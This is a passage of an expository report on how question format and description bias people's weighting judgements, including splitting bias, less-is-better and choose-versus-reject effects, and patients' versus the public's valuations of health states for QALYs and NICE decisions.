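A longer list can change a decision. In an invented example, one town scores 9 on health and 5 on both work and family, while another scores 5 on health and 7 on both work and family. The first town wins only if health has more than a third of the total weight, so it loses when health is listed as one item and wins when health is listed as three.

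Splitting bias can also arise without any extra attention to the divided feature. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* attributes it partly to people answering by rank. Someone might give 100 points to the feature they care about most, 90 to the next and 80 to the third, whatever the features are. The third then gets 80 points out of 270, or 30 percent. If the researcher splits it in two and the person gives the halves 80 and 70, the halves together get 150 out of 340, or 44 percent. In the same experiment, dividing a feature sometimes lowered its weight, which a simple account based on attention would not predict.

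In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) showed that weights averaged across many people tend towards equality and don't describe how individuals behave. If three people each care almost entirely about a different feature, their average weights are equal even though none of them weighs the features equally. A researcher who splits a feature should therefore check whether individuals' weights change, as well as the average.

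The evidence from real decisions is less direct than the evidence from the laboratory. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, examined 61 decisions about energy and the environment and found that the structure of a tree of objectives could substantially influence the weights. But nobody assigned these trees at random, so the analysts may have divided some objectives more finely because more was at stake in them.

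Warning people about splitting bias doesn't reliably prevent it. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested instruction and training with students and local residents in a real case of lake and river regulation. According to Marttunen and colleagues, the bias has appeared even when researchers told participants to avoid it.

Changing the procedure may work better. Some analysts ask for the weights of the broad objectives before showing what each contains. This stops people from weighting three health items separately against work and family. But it can create the opposite problem if people give each broad objective a similar weight. An attribute that has an objective to itself then keeps all of that weight, while one of five attributes under another objective gets only a share. Researchers can also infer the weights from people's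 judgements of whole options. Weber and colleagues found that this method was affected somewhat less.

### Fault trees and unpacking

People estimate probabilities in a similar way. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used *fault trees*, diagrams that list the possible causes of a failure, such as a car that won't start. People underestimated the probability of causes that the diagram left under "other". In 1994 Tversky and Koehler described an *unpacking effect*, in which listing the members of a category makes the whole category seem more likely. Schkade and Kahneman considered the fault-tree effect an instance of the focusing illusion, and thought a similar process might explain unpacking.

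Splitting bias resembles both, since a listed item gains weight at the expense of unlisted ones. Researchers can check whether the short or the long list gives better estimates of car breakdowns by comparing them with the real frequencies, but they have no such record of how much health should matter in choosing a town. If its weight changes when "health" is split into "pain", "mobility" and "sleep", at least one of the answers must be wrong, but the change doesn't show which.

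The longer list could give the better answer. Someone who had forgotten how badly they sleep near a main road may be right to give health more weight once "sleep" appears on the form. Respondents might also take three lines about health as a sign that the researcher considers health important. Comparing a long list with a short one can't separate these explanations from a focusing illusion. Dividing every feature equally finely helps, because no feature then gains weight just by taking up more lines.

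### What the features are called, and how much they vary

The name of a feature can draw attention to the wrong thing. Marttunen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people comparing ways to control pollution gave too much weight to emissions relative to illness, which was the reason for caring about emissions. This is close to a focusing illusion, because people judged the result by a visible stand-in for it. Researchers can reduce this risk by naming the outcome itself when they know enough to predict it.

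Other names affect weights for reasons that have little to do with attention. There is some evidence that people give environmental and social aims more weight than economic ones, perhaps because caring about them seems more moral or acceptable.

A question such as "How important is cost?" also leaves out how much the cost varies. Cost may hardly matter if the cheapest and most expensive plans differ by €100,000, but it should matter more if they differ by €500,000. People adjust the weight they give a feature too little when its range changes, although they do better when the question states the range. The students in the California study rated the importance of climate without being given a range, so some may have been thinking of a slightly colder winter and others of the difference between Ohio and Los Angeles.

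### One option at a time, or two side by side

Anyone who collects ratings, whether of job applicants or AI outputs, has to decide whether people should judge one option at a time or compare several. In 1998 the psychologist Christopher Hsee showed that this choice can reverse people's preferences. People who imagined receiving a $45 scarf thought the giver more generous than people who imagined receiving a $55 coat. The scarf was near the top of the price range for scarves, and the coat near the bottom for coats. Hsee called this the *less-is-better effect*. In another study, people judging one serving of ice cream valued a small one that overflowed its cup above a larger one that didn't fill its cup, but people who saw both preferred the larger serving.

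The result has held up unusually well. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) retested 28 published findings. They measured many of the effects with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread of the answers. The median d fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications, but the gift study's d rose from 0.69 to 0.78.

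Few people know whether seven ounces of ice cream is a lot without a second serving to compare it with, but anyone can see that a cup is overflowing, so people seem to give too much weight to how full the cup is. This looks like a focusing illusion, although the amount of ice cream is also in plain view. People who judge the scarf's price against other scarves may also be answering the question as they understand it, because a "generous" gift can mean one that is lavish for its kind.

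Comparing options side by side can also cause a focusing illusion, because it makes their differences stand out. Kőszegi and Szeidl's model predicts that people will then give those differences more weight. Someone choosing between two apartments may pay much more for a slightly larger kitchen, but after moving in, they no longer see the smaller one for comparison. Students in the California study could make a similar comparison between their own region and the other one when they imagined living there.

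Neither format is always more accurate. Seeing options together helps when people need a standard to make sense of a number, such as a serving size. Judging options one at a time is closer to everyday life when the question is how a feature will feel to someone who lives with it. A researcher who is unsure can use both formats and look for features that matter only when options are compared.

### Choosing and matching

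A researcher can ask people which of two options they prefer, or ask them to fill in a missing number that would make the options equally good. The second task is called *matching*. If people's preferences were settled, both tasks should reveal the same preferences.

In 1988 Tversky, Sattath and Slovic showed that people's preferences often depend on whether they choose between two options or fill in a missing figure to make them equally good. In one problem, people considered two road-safety programs. One would leave 500 deaths a year and cost $55 million, and the other would leave 570 deaths and cost $12 million. About two-thirds of the people asked to choose took the program that saved more lives. Others saw the same programs with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. Hardly any of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved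 more lives. Most implied that an extra $43 million was too much to spend to prevent 70 deaths, or about $614,000 for each.

Choosing thus gave more weight to the attribute that most people consider more important. Attention could be part of the reason, but Tversky and colleagues emphasized the kind of reasoning that each task invites. People can choose the program that is better on the most important attribute, and they can easily defend that choice. To fill in a missing number, they have to trade lives against money. The result shows that weights depend on the task, but it doesn't show a focusing illusion, because nobody has an independent measure of how much a government should spend to save a life.

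Matching has its own problems. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) is about a version of matching that decision analysts use to calculate weights. In an invented example, rents range from €1,000 to €1,500 and commutes from 10 to 60 minutes. One apartment has the highest rent and the shortest commute, and another has the longest commute. A person then says what rent would make the second as attractive as the first.

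If they answer €1,250, half the range of rents is worth as much to them as the whole range of commutes. Assuming that each euro and each minute counts equally, the weight on commuting is half the weight on rent:

w(commute) = 0.5 × w(rent).

The weights add up to 1, so rent gets two-thirds and commuting one-third. With three attributes, the analyst needs at least two such questions and usually includes one attribute in both.

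Sun and colleagues gave 336 people a choice of apartments with three attributes, one of which was repeated as a reference point, and found that the weights depended on which attribute was repeated. They called the effect anchoring, although it came from the attribute itself and not from a number mentioned earlier. They predicted that the repeated attribute would gain weight if it was the most important one and lose weight if it was the least important. This doesn't fit a simple focusing account, in which the repeated attribute should always gain weight. Using both the most and least important attributes as reference points reduced the bias.

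### Choosing and rejecting

Choosing one of two options means rejecting the other, so it should not matter whether a question asks people to choose or to reject. If 60 percent of people choose an option, about 40 percent of a similar group should reject it. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported exceptions. He paired an ordinary option with one that had more good features and more bad ones, such as a parent in a custody case who is very close to the child but often travels for work. The share of people who chose the mixed option and the share of a similar group who rejected it added up to more than 100 percent.

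Shafir proposed that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject. Suppose the mixed parent's strengths are worth +4 and weaknesses −4, while the ordinary parent scores 0. With a weight of 0.6 on strengths and 0.4 on weaknesses, the mixed parent scores +0.8 and gets custody. When people are asked who should be denied custody, the weights swap, and the same parent scores −0.8 and is denied it.

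Of the response formats described here, this would be the clearest case of a question shifting attention, because a single word determines which features people look for. It is also the hardest to reproduce. Klein and colleagues repeated the custody problem and did not find the effect. Another team then repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with their original wording. Two gave results like his, two gave the opposite result and four showed no effect.

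That team thought its results better fitted a different explanation, which Douglas Wedell had proposed in 1997: people give differences between the options more weight when they choose than when they reject. On this view, choosing makes people weigh both advantages and disadvantages more heavily, rather than focusing them on the advantages.

Shafir and his colleague Nathan Cheek replied that some features in the old problems no longer seemed as good or as bad to people as the theory required. After testing the features first and rewriting one problem, they found the effect again. Their reply is fair, since the theory depends on which features people see as strengths, but it also means that nobody can predict the effect from the wording alone. A researcher who suspects the effect in a questionnaire can ask half the respondents which option to accept and the other half which to turn down, then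 check whether the two percentages for each option add up to about 100.

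## Valuing states of health

A health service with a limited budget has to compare treatments with very different effects. One drug may give people with cancer a few extra months, while another clears up eczema without lengthening anyone's life. To compare them, health economists need a number for how good or bad it is to live in a particular state of health. They often get it by describing the state and asking people to value it. The focusing illusion can therefore distort the answers, and those errors can affect which treatments patients receive.

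The usual unit of comparison is the *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, equal to one year in full health. As *Protocols for TTO Valuations of Health States Worse than Dead* explains, analysts multiply the time someone spends in a state by the value of that state. Full health has a value of 1 and being dead 0, so ten years in a state valued at 0.7 count as 7 QALYs.

NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service in England, divides a new treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it provides (NICE, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update*, 2026). If a new drug costs £30,000 more than the old one and provides two more QALYs, it costs £15,000 per extra QALY.

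### Three ways to value a state

The simplest method is a rating scale. *Health state utilities for non small cell lung cancer* describes interviews in which members of the public rated health states from 0 (immediate death) to 100 (perfect health). A rating of 70 becomes a value of 0.7. The task is easy, but people give up nothing by rating a state too low.

In a *standard gamble*, a person chooses between living in a given state of health for the rest of their life and taking a treatment that will either restore perfect health or kill them at once. *Quality of life in age-related macular degeneration* explains that the interviewer looks for the highest risk of death the person would accept. Someone who would accept a risk of up to 30 percent values the state at 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

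A *time trade-off* asks people to give up time instead of taking a risk. Suppose an interviewer asks a woman to imagine living for 10 years in a state and then dying. She would rather have that than 5 years in full health, but would prefer 9 years in full health to the 10 years of illness. The interviewer keeps changing the number until she finds the two lives equally good, which happens at 7 years. If v is the value of the state,

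10 × v = 7 × 1, so v = 0.7.

On the same calculation, the colostomy patients who would give up 18 months out of ten years valued their condition at 0.85.

The calculation assumes that every year matters equally to the person answering. A father who wants to see his children grow up might refuse to give up any time, however bad he thinks the state is. The ordinary task also cannot produce a value below 0, so researchers use a modified task for states that some people consider worse than death.

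One argument for the time trade-off, given in *An experience- and preference-based EQ-5D-3L value set*, is that it involves a sacrifice, as decisions about scarce resources do. But the choice of method affects the values. In three studies described in *Time trade-off health state utility values for depression* (Balázs, Erdősi and colleagues, 2022), people valued their own depression using all three methods. Rating scales gave the lowest values and standard gambles the highest. One likely reason is that many people are reluctant to take any risk of dying, even to escape a state they dislike. *Do we agree on health state outcomes?* (2026) found only small average differences between the time trade-off and other measures, but the differences varied considerably between studies.

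### How a value changes the benefit of a treatment

In a 1978 study by Sackett and Torrance, patients on dialysis for kidney failure rated their quality of life at 0.56, while healthy people estimated it at 0.39. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) cites this as an early example of the gap between patients' ratings and other people's estimates.

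The table applies these values to two hypothetical treatments. One keeps a patient alive on dialysis for ten years when they would otherwise have died. The other gives ten years of full health to someone who would otherwise have spent them on dialysis.

| QALYs gained | Patients' value (0.56) | Healthy people's value (0.39) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more years of life on dialysis | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Ten years of full health instead of dialysis | 4.4 | 6.1 |

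If each treatment cost £100,000, keeping the patient alive would cost about £18,000 per QALY using the patients' value and £26,000 using the healthy people's. The corresponding figures for restoring full health would be about £23,000 and £16,000. Keeping the patient alive is therefore more cost-effective using the patients' value, while restoring full health is more cost-effective using the healthy people's.

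Overestimating how bad an illness is thus makes curing it look more worthwhile but extending the lives of people who have it look less worthwhile, so neither group's values are better for patients in every case.

### Descriptions made up of problems

Most valuation studies need a standard way to describe states of health. A common choice is the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five levels of severity for each of these five dimensions, which makes 3,125 possible states.

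A respondent might have to value a life with moderate problems walking, slight problems washing and dressing, severe problems with usual activities, moderate pain and no anxiety. Every line mentions a problem or its absence. The description leaves out whether the person has a happy marriage or enjoys cooking, so the respondent has little to think about besides those problems.

The weighted average from the start of the report shows how much this might matter. There, a life with good health scored 7, and poor health reduced the score to 6.5 when health had its proper weight of 0.1. If someone's time trade-off reflects these scores, 10 years at 6.5 are worth about 9.3 years at 7, so they value the state at 0.93. If the description raises the weight on health to 0.4, the life seems to score only 5.0. Ten years then seem worth about 7.1 healthy ones, and the value falls to 0.71. The illness is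 the same, but the loss that a cure would prevent has risen from 0.07 to 0.29 of a QALY per year.

Adding a line about friends or work to the description of an illness might not solve the problem. Health services want to know how much the illness itself matters, regardless of who has it, and if the description mentions a happy marriage, respondents could end up valuing the marriage too.

### The dialysis study

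Riis and colleagues wanted to know whether healthy people are too gloomy about life on dialysis or patients describe their lives too cheerfully. They compared 49 dialysis patients in Michigan with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and similar age and education. The patients typically needed three sessions a week of about three hours each. On a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), patients rated their health 3.8 on average, and healthy participants rated theirs 2.2.

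In the study mentioned earlier, both groups carried handheld computers for a week. At each beep, participants rated the mood they had been in just before it, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). The patients answered an average of 39 times and the healthy participants 43 times.

After the week, participants estimated what share of it they had spent in each mood, and what share of a typical week they would spend in each. Both groups also read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated what their moods would be if they were that patient. The researchers told nearly all the healthy participants to imagine having been on dialysis for at least a year. Patients also estimated what their moods would be if they had never had kidney disease. The researchers converted each set of estimates into an average.

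| Average mood (−2 to 2) | Patients | Healthy participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled for that week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Estimated for a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagined on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined without ever having kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

The small difference in reported mood could easily be due to chance. With so few participants, the patients' true average could still be as much as about 0.3 points lower than the healthy participants'. But healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by 1.05 points, more than three times that much, from 0.67 in a typical week to −0.38. They expected to feel bad on average, although the patients' average mood was good.

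Patients also recalled their week accurately, so they showed no sign of exaggerating their happiness. Healthy people remembered their own week as worse than it had been. Riis and colleagues thought this might also lead them to underestimate other people's moods, but this bias can explain only a small part of an error of more than one point.

The description seems to have been fair, since patients who read it imagined almost the same mood as they reported for a typical week. They may have filled in the rest of the person's life from their own experience, whereas healthy readers had only the description. Or they may have repeated their estimate for a typical week.

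Only 35 percent of eligible patients agreed to take part, and they may have been happier than the others. Riis and colleagues asked most of those who declined about their usual mood, which averaged 0.74, close to the participants' 0.70. However, about a fifth of those who declined didn't answer, and many said they were too tired from treatment to complete the questionnaire, so the most exhausted patients may be missing. All the participants had been on dialysis for at least three months, so the study doesn't show how people feel when they start.

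### How large the gap is across illnesses

The gap in valuations is usually much smaller than the dialysis study might suggest. In *Mind the gap*, Peeters (2011) presented a meta-analysis, first published with Anne Stiggelbout, of 30 studies in which both patients and other people, such as members of the public or health professionals, valued states of health. Patients gave higher values on average, but the difference was only 0.05 with the time trade-off and 0.04 with rating scales. There was no detectable difference with the standard gamble. Peeters thought this was probably because reluctance to take risks had pushed both groups' values towards the top of the scale.

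The average combines studies in which patients valued different things. When patients valued their own health with a time trade-off and others valued a description, patients' values were 0.24 higher, compared with only 0.02 higher when both groups valued a description. Over ten years, these differences would change the benefit of a cure by 2.4 and 0.2 QALYs respectively. But only three of the time trade-off studies asked patients about their own health, and the contrast was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons Peeters made.

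An earlier meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, found no reliable gap, whether patients valued their own health or both groups valued descriptions of health states. Peeters noted that it covered only 11 studies and sometimes counted several results from one study as independent. *The EORTC QLU-C10D discrete choice experiment for cancer patients* cites both reviews and concludes that there is still no consensus on whether a systematic difference exists.

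Newer work on particular illnesses also gives mixed results. *A Systematic Literature Review of Health Utility Values in Breast Cancer* found that patients gave health states higher values than the public did, but the gap was much smaller when researchers classified the states by treatment rather than by stage of cancer. *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer* also found that the public gave lower values than survivors did, but noted that the gap seems to vary by disease.

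Some published gaps between patients' and the public's valuations come partly from comparing different methods. *Utility Values for Advanced Soft Tissue Sarcoma Health States* reports that patients valued a progressing cancer at 0.56, while the British public valued it at 0.30. The patients filled in the EQ-5D, while the public did a time trade-off. The patients also came from a trial that recruited only people whose cancer had responded well to chemotherapy.

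The difference is reversed for depression. Balázs and colleagues pooled studies that used the time trade-off to value written descriptions of depression, and found that people with depression gave lower values, on average, than people without it.

| Described state | People without depression | People with depression |
|---|---|---|
| Mild depression | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Moderate depression | 0.73 | 0.57 |
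| Severe depression | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The result comes from only six studies, whose descriptions differed widely, and the gap for severe depression could be due to chance. If it is real, using depressed people's values would raise the estimated benefit of curing moderate depression from 0.27 to 0.43 QALYs a year. Peeters excluded mental illness, so her results cannot show whether the usual gap applies to it.

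People with mental illness also rate their own health as poor. In *Health-related quality of life in psychiatric outpatients*, patients rated their health about 30 points lower than the general population did, on a scale from 0 to 100. These ratings alone don't show that their lives were worse, since dialysis patients rated their health much lower than healthy people did but reported similar moods. But low mood is central to depression, so a depressed person is unlikely to combine poor health with an ordinary mood the way a dialysis patient can.

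### Four explanations for the gap

One explanation is that patients use the scale differently, for example by calling a day good when they mean good for a day on dialysis. *Response shifting*, a review of interview studies, found that researchers in ten of 14 studies saw evidence that patients had changed their standards. Some patients compared themselves with people in poorer health or lowered their expectations. But lowering expectations can also make people happier, so these interviews can't show whether patients' feelings had changed or only how they described them.

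The experiments are evidence against scale use as the main cause of the gap. If the gap arose because patients used vague labels more generously, scales with clearly defined points should have narrowed it. Riis and colleagues report that such scales widened it in a 2003 study by Baron and others. They also cite then-unpublished work by Lacey and colleagues in which the gap persisted on scales that patients could not adjust to suit their situation. The test with 26 other circumstances, from dandruff to quadriplegia, gave a similar result.

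Even so, differences in scale use could explain one puzzling result of the dialysis study. Patients thought they would average 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above the 0.83 that healthy people reported. Riis and colleagues took this as a sign that patients didn't realise how fully they had adapted. But if patients rated all moods more generously, they would also rate a healthy person's mood higher than the healthy person would. Their estimates would then imply that kidney disease lowered their mood by about 0.55 points, from 1.16 to their typical 0.61. Healthy people expected a drop of 1.05 points, so they would still have exaggerated the harm, but by a factor of about two instead of eight.

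The second explanation is that healthy people neglect adaptation, and the third is the focusing illusion. Either would lead to the same gloomy prediction, which participants still made when told to imagine at least a year on dialysis.

The patients' predictions don't show which of these two explanations is right either. Patients knew what their ordinary days were like, but they still expected to be much happier without kidney disease. Riis and colleagues suggested that the patients had imagined the joy of recovering, which would not last. The patients may also have focused on kidney disease because the question mentioned it, and forgotten that healthy people have troubles too. Riis and colleagues considered the focusing illusion less plausible than neglect of adaptation, citing two earlier studies. Exercises that make people think about either adaptation or the rest of life test the two explanations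 more directly.

The fourth explanation is that illness changes what people value. Ludwig, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues, in *To What Extent Do Patient Preferences Differ From General Population Preferences?*, compared patients with the public in Germany and Spain. In both countries, patients gave more importance to mobility, self-care and usual activities than the public did, and less to pain and to anxiety or depression. Patients may have learned that they can live with pain as long as they can still dress themselves and go out. If so, the two groups can disagree without either being mistaken.

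Changed values cannot explain why healthy people mispredicted mood, because they were estimating how they would feel, not what they would care about. Changed values could explain a gap in time trade-offs, where people say what they would sacrifice. But if patients' values had changed so that illness mattered less overall, they should have rated written descriptions of health higher, as well as their own health. In Peeters's analysis, they rated the descriptions almost the same as other people did. This also counts against the idea that patients rate everything more generously.

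A focusing illusion would fit this pattern, because a written description can make patients concentrate on symptoms just as it does anyone else. But many patients were valuing states they had never been in, so their experience of illness may not have helped. Peeters suggested instead that people may value a state more highly when it is already theirs, because they dislike losing what they have. Finding out how much the description matters would require studies in which the same patients value both their own health and an accurate description of it.

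The findings on depression are hard to explain by an error that only makes outsiders too pessimistic. In terms of the worked example, outsiders might give depression too much weight but also underestimate how bad it feels, and the second mistake could be larger. Depressed people might instead value these states less because depression makes the future look bleak, or because some of them place less value on staying alive. Balázs and colleagues' results are compatible with each of these explanations.

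### Whose values health services use now

Researchers usually ask a sample of people to value some EQ-5D states and then use a statistical model to estimate the rest. The result is a *value set*, which turns any combination of answers to the questionnaire into a single number. In its manuals, NICE calls for value sets based on choices made by a representative sample of the UK public, as in a time trade-off. The public's preferences therefore determine how much each problem counts when patients report their own health in the questionnaire.

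Until 2026, NICE relied on preferences collected in the early 1990s. On 27 August 2026, it adopted a new value set for the EQ-5D-5L, based on time trade-offs by 1,200 adults across the United Kingdom. According to *EQ-5D population norms for England*, the new set gives relatively more weight to anxiety or depression and to usual activities than the old one.

A comparison in *Abstracts Presented at the 32nd Annual Conference* of the International Society for Quality of Life Research found that pain still had the largest effect on how the public valued states of health. Anxiety or depression had moved from third place to second, ahead of mobility. People may now take mental illness more seriously, but the researchers had also changed their methods, so the comparison can't show how much opinions have changed.

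NICE commissioned a study of how the new values would have affected 39 past decisions. Cancer drugs became more cost-effective, with the cost per QALY falling by a median of 12 percent. Drugs for other conditions that improved quality of life without extending life, including treatments for migraine, ulcerative colitis and eczema, became less cost-effective. Their cost per QALY rose by a median of 59 percent, an increase that would take a treatment from £20,000 per QALY to £31,800. Among drugs that extended the lives of people with conditions other than cancer, the cost per QALY fell in seven of 11 cases.

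The reason is the same as in the dialysis example. Patients generally scored higher under the new set, so each extra year of life counted for more, but there was less room for a treatment to improve quality of life. NICE acknowledged that the change could disadvantage some people with chronic and disabling conditions. NICE's sample was small and not designed to match all its work exactly, but Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that the British drug industry's trade association, whose members have a financial interest in the outcome, found the same general pattern in 71 appraisals.

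The choice of value set doesn't always matter this much. *Choice and impact of EQ-5D-5L value set in cost-utility analyses* applied value sets from different countries to two multinational trials. The highest and lowest measured gains in quality of life differed by an average of only 0.013 in one trial and 0.008 in the other.

Unlike NICE, Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency prefers, in its guidelines, values from people who are in a health state to values from people who imagine it. *An Experience-Based Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L in Germany* provides a value set of this kind, based on surveys in which 8,114 members of the public rated their own current health. The German values were slightly lower for mild problems and much higher for severe ones than those in a Dutch value set for imagined states.

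The German survey shows that a health service can use people's experience of their own health without surveying only patients. It has to decide whose values to use and whether those people should value their own health or an imagined state. A survey that asks the public about their own health will include both healthy and sick people, but few in the worst states. Those few may also be older or poorer than the rest, which could affect their ratings.

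### The case for each side

The main argument for using patients' values is that patients know what the state is like. If the public exaggerates how unpleasant dialysis is, a health service that follows the public's views may spend money preventing misery that doesn't exist. Riis and colleagues warned that this could take resources away from programs that do prevent misery.

The main argument for using the public's values is that the decision affects everyone. Members of the public pay for the health service, and most don't know which illness they will have. ISPOR's *Differences Between Patients' And General Population's Measures Of Quality Of Life Vary* (2014) describes the public's values as reflecting a social perspective on how to distribute resources. This argument is a good reason to let the public decide how to weigh pain against immobility, but a weaker reason to rely on their guesses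 about how patients feel, because people can have a right to decide without being well informed about life with an illness.

Defenders of public values also argue that if patients have adapted to a serious disability, using their high ratings would reduce the benefit credited to curing it. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of the arguments, quotes philosophers who compare such patients to a happy slave. The slave's contentment doesn't make freedom worthless, which supports Loewenstein and Ubel's view that a disability can harm people without making them feel worse. Some people also argue that patients deny how much they have lost.

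But the dialysis study found no sign that patients misreported their happiness, and the comparison with slavery isn't a reason to assume that they do. The same review tentatively concluded that people who have experienced a state are the most accurate source of information about it, unless new research shows that they are no better informed than people who read a description.

Under Loewenstein and Ubel's proposal for informed public deliberation, a health service could accept this conclusion and still let the public make the trade-offs, after telling them what patients' lives are like. But Powell, Karimi and colleagues (2022) noted in *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation* that researchers still had a limited understanding of why valuations of imagined and experienced health differ. Until they know more, it is hard to decide which differences are mistakes to correct rather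 than preferences to respect.

Patients who are asked to value their own health also have to imagine a different state. In a time trade-off, a dialysis patient compares life on dialysis with full health, which the patient may not have experienced for years. Riis and colleagues believed that patients expect full health to make them happier than it would. If so, patients will offer to give up too many years for it, and may undervalue their present lives even though they know those lives better than anyone else does.

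## Helping judges take a wider view

Judges may imagine an unfamiliar life more accurately if a researcher first gives them a short task. A *defocusing exercise* makes them think about the rest of life before they judge one feature of it, which should lower an inflated attention weight. An *adaptation exercise* makes them think about how feelings about a circumstance change with time, which should correct their estimate of how bad the feature itself is. If only one of these exercises changes judges' answers, that suggests which error they were making.

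### A diary of an ordinary day

The best evidence for defocusing comes from a study of college football fans. In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) recruited 88 fans at the University of Virginia and Virginia Tech a month or two before the two schools played each other. About half began with what looked like a separate "diary study". They estimated how many hours they would spend on ten activities, such as classes, meals and studying, on a particular day just after the game, then wrote down what they expected to be doing that day, hour by hour. They then predicted how happy they would be after a win and after a loss, on a scale from 1 to 9, for the day of the game and the week that followed. The other fans made only these happiness predictions.

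Fans who had filled in the diary expected the result to affect them less over the next three days, and expected to think about the game less. Their predictions for the moment the game ended were about the same as everyone else's.

To check whether the more moderate predictions were also more accurate, the researchers measured how fans really felt. In a later season, 263 fans rated their happiness on Mondays or Tuesdays, and Saturday's result made no reliable difference to their ratings. Some also listed what they had been thinking about that day, and only three of their 283 answers mentioned the game.

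In the third experiment, the same 27 Virginia fans made predictions and later reported how they felt. Virginia won the game. The table compares the fans' happiness the next day with their happiness when they made the predictions.

| | Predicted change | Reported change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diary | +1.43 | −0.14 | 1.57 |
| Diary | +0.08 | −0.54 | 0.62 |

The error was less than half as large among fans who had filled in the diary. But with so few students, a difference this big would turn up about one time in ten even if the diary did nothing. The diary group also started happier (7.46 compared with 6.71), which left less room on the scale for a rise. That can't explain much of the result, since their average prediction of about 7.5 was still well below 9.

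The diary might work because people realise that other activities will take their mind off the game, or because they expect the feelings from those activities to cancel out their feelings about the game. To test this, Wilson and colleagues asked 73 students to imagine an accident in space that killed several astronauts. One group first filled in a diary of pleasant, unpleasant and neutral activities, and another filled in a diary of only neutral ones, such as cooking. Both groups expected the accident to affect them less than students without a diary did, and the two diaries worked about equally well. This favours the distraction explanation, since cooking has little emotional effect to offset a tragedy. However, with only about 25 students per group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the diaries.

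Students might also have guessed what the researchers wanted. In the last experiment, the diary covered a typical weekday instead of a date close to the event. The 62 students imagined that the United States had defeated Iraq. Those without a diary expected their happiness to rise by 2.16 points on average, and those with one by 1.08. When asked, nobody who had filled in the diary correctly identified the study's purpose.

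The exercise requires only one extra questionnaire, but Wilson and colleagues doubted that it would much improve predictions about major events such as winning the lottery or becoming paralysed.

### From football to paraplegia

Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues (2001), in *Do Nonpatients Underestimate the Quality of Life Associated with Chronic Health Conditions*, tested a defocusing exercise in three experiments. Members of the public rated the quality of life of someone with paraplegia, a leg amputated below the knee or partial blindness. The exercise had them consider how the condition would affect a broad range of areas of life. Some people rated the condition before and after the exercise, and others only afterwards. The researchers also varied which areas people considered, how they recorded their answers and whether they rated their own lives first.

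If people had been overlooking the parts of life that the condition doesn't affect, the exercise should have raised their ratings. It raised them significantly in only one of ten versions of the questionnaire, and the increase was small. With that many versions, one such result could easily be due to chance. Ubel and colleagues concluded that they could not show that a focusing illusion contributed significantly to the gap between patients and the public.

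Unlike the football diary, which asked students about an ordinary day, the health exercise asked people how paraplegia would affect each area of life, so they kept thinking about paraplegia throughout. They may have finished with a longer list of things it would spoil.

The worked example shows how this could cancel the benefit. With a weight of 0.4 on health, the judge thinks ill health causes a loss of 2.0 points. Suppose the exercise lowers the weight to the correct 0.1, which cuts the loss to 0.5, but also leads the judge to think that the illness would lower each of the other nine aspects of life by 1.7 points. Those aspects have a combined weight of 0.9, so they add a loss of about 1.5, and the total is still about 2.0 even though the focusing illusion is gone.

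A diary that left out the illness might not work either. A student who writes down Monday's classes and lunch can see that they have nothing to do with football. Someone imagining paraplegia may think of the steps up to the classroom and the queue in the cafeteria, so class and lunch, which distract from a game, become reminders of the wheelchair. A paraplegic who has used a ramp for ten years may not think about it, but the person filling in the diary doesn't know that.

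Healthy people seem to focus too narrowly when they imagine being ill. In a study by Peeters and others, Dutch interviewers asked 124 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to name up to five things that had been important to their health in the past week. Another 65 people read a description of the disease and answered as if they had it. The table shows the percentage who named at least one thing in each area.

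| Area | Patients | People imagining arthritis |
|---|---|---|
| Sports and mobility | 27 | 49 |
| Work | 26 | 46 |
| Leisure activities | 23 | 37 |
| Family | 38 | 20 |
| Health problems unrelated to arthritis | 23 | 2 |

The differences for leisure and family were not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The difference in tone was clearer. The researchers scored each answer as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1) and averaged each person's scores. The median was 0 for patients and −0.75 for people imagining the disease. For example, a patient might say that they often swim, while someone imagining arthritis might say that they could no longer walk far.

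The comparison isn't entirely fair to the people who imagined the illness. They read about a somewhat worse state than the average patient's, and the description gave them no reason to mention a second illness. They were also more educated than the patients, and more of them were women. Still, their answers seem largely to fit the focusing illusion. The study doesn't show how much this narrow focus lowers the value people give to a state of health, so it is compatible with the exercise's failure. People can think mainly about what an illness takes away and still be wrong mostly because they expect the loss to keep hurting.

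### Thinking about how feelings change

*Disability and Sunshine* (Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein, 2005) compared defocusing exercises with exercises that prompt people to think about emotional adaptation. The adaptation exercises raised people's estimates of the quality of life with a disability, but the defocusing exercises did not. This suggests that the public misjudges disability mainly because people forget that feelings fade, and that the focusing illusion contributes little to the error.

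That conclusion is probably too strong. A successful exercise shows that people had not fully taken something into account, but an exercise may fail just because it was poor. If people still think about the disability as much as before after defocusing, we haven't learned what would happen if they thought about it less.

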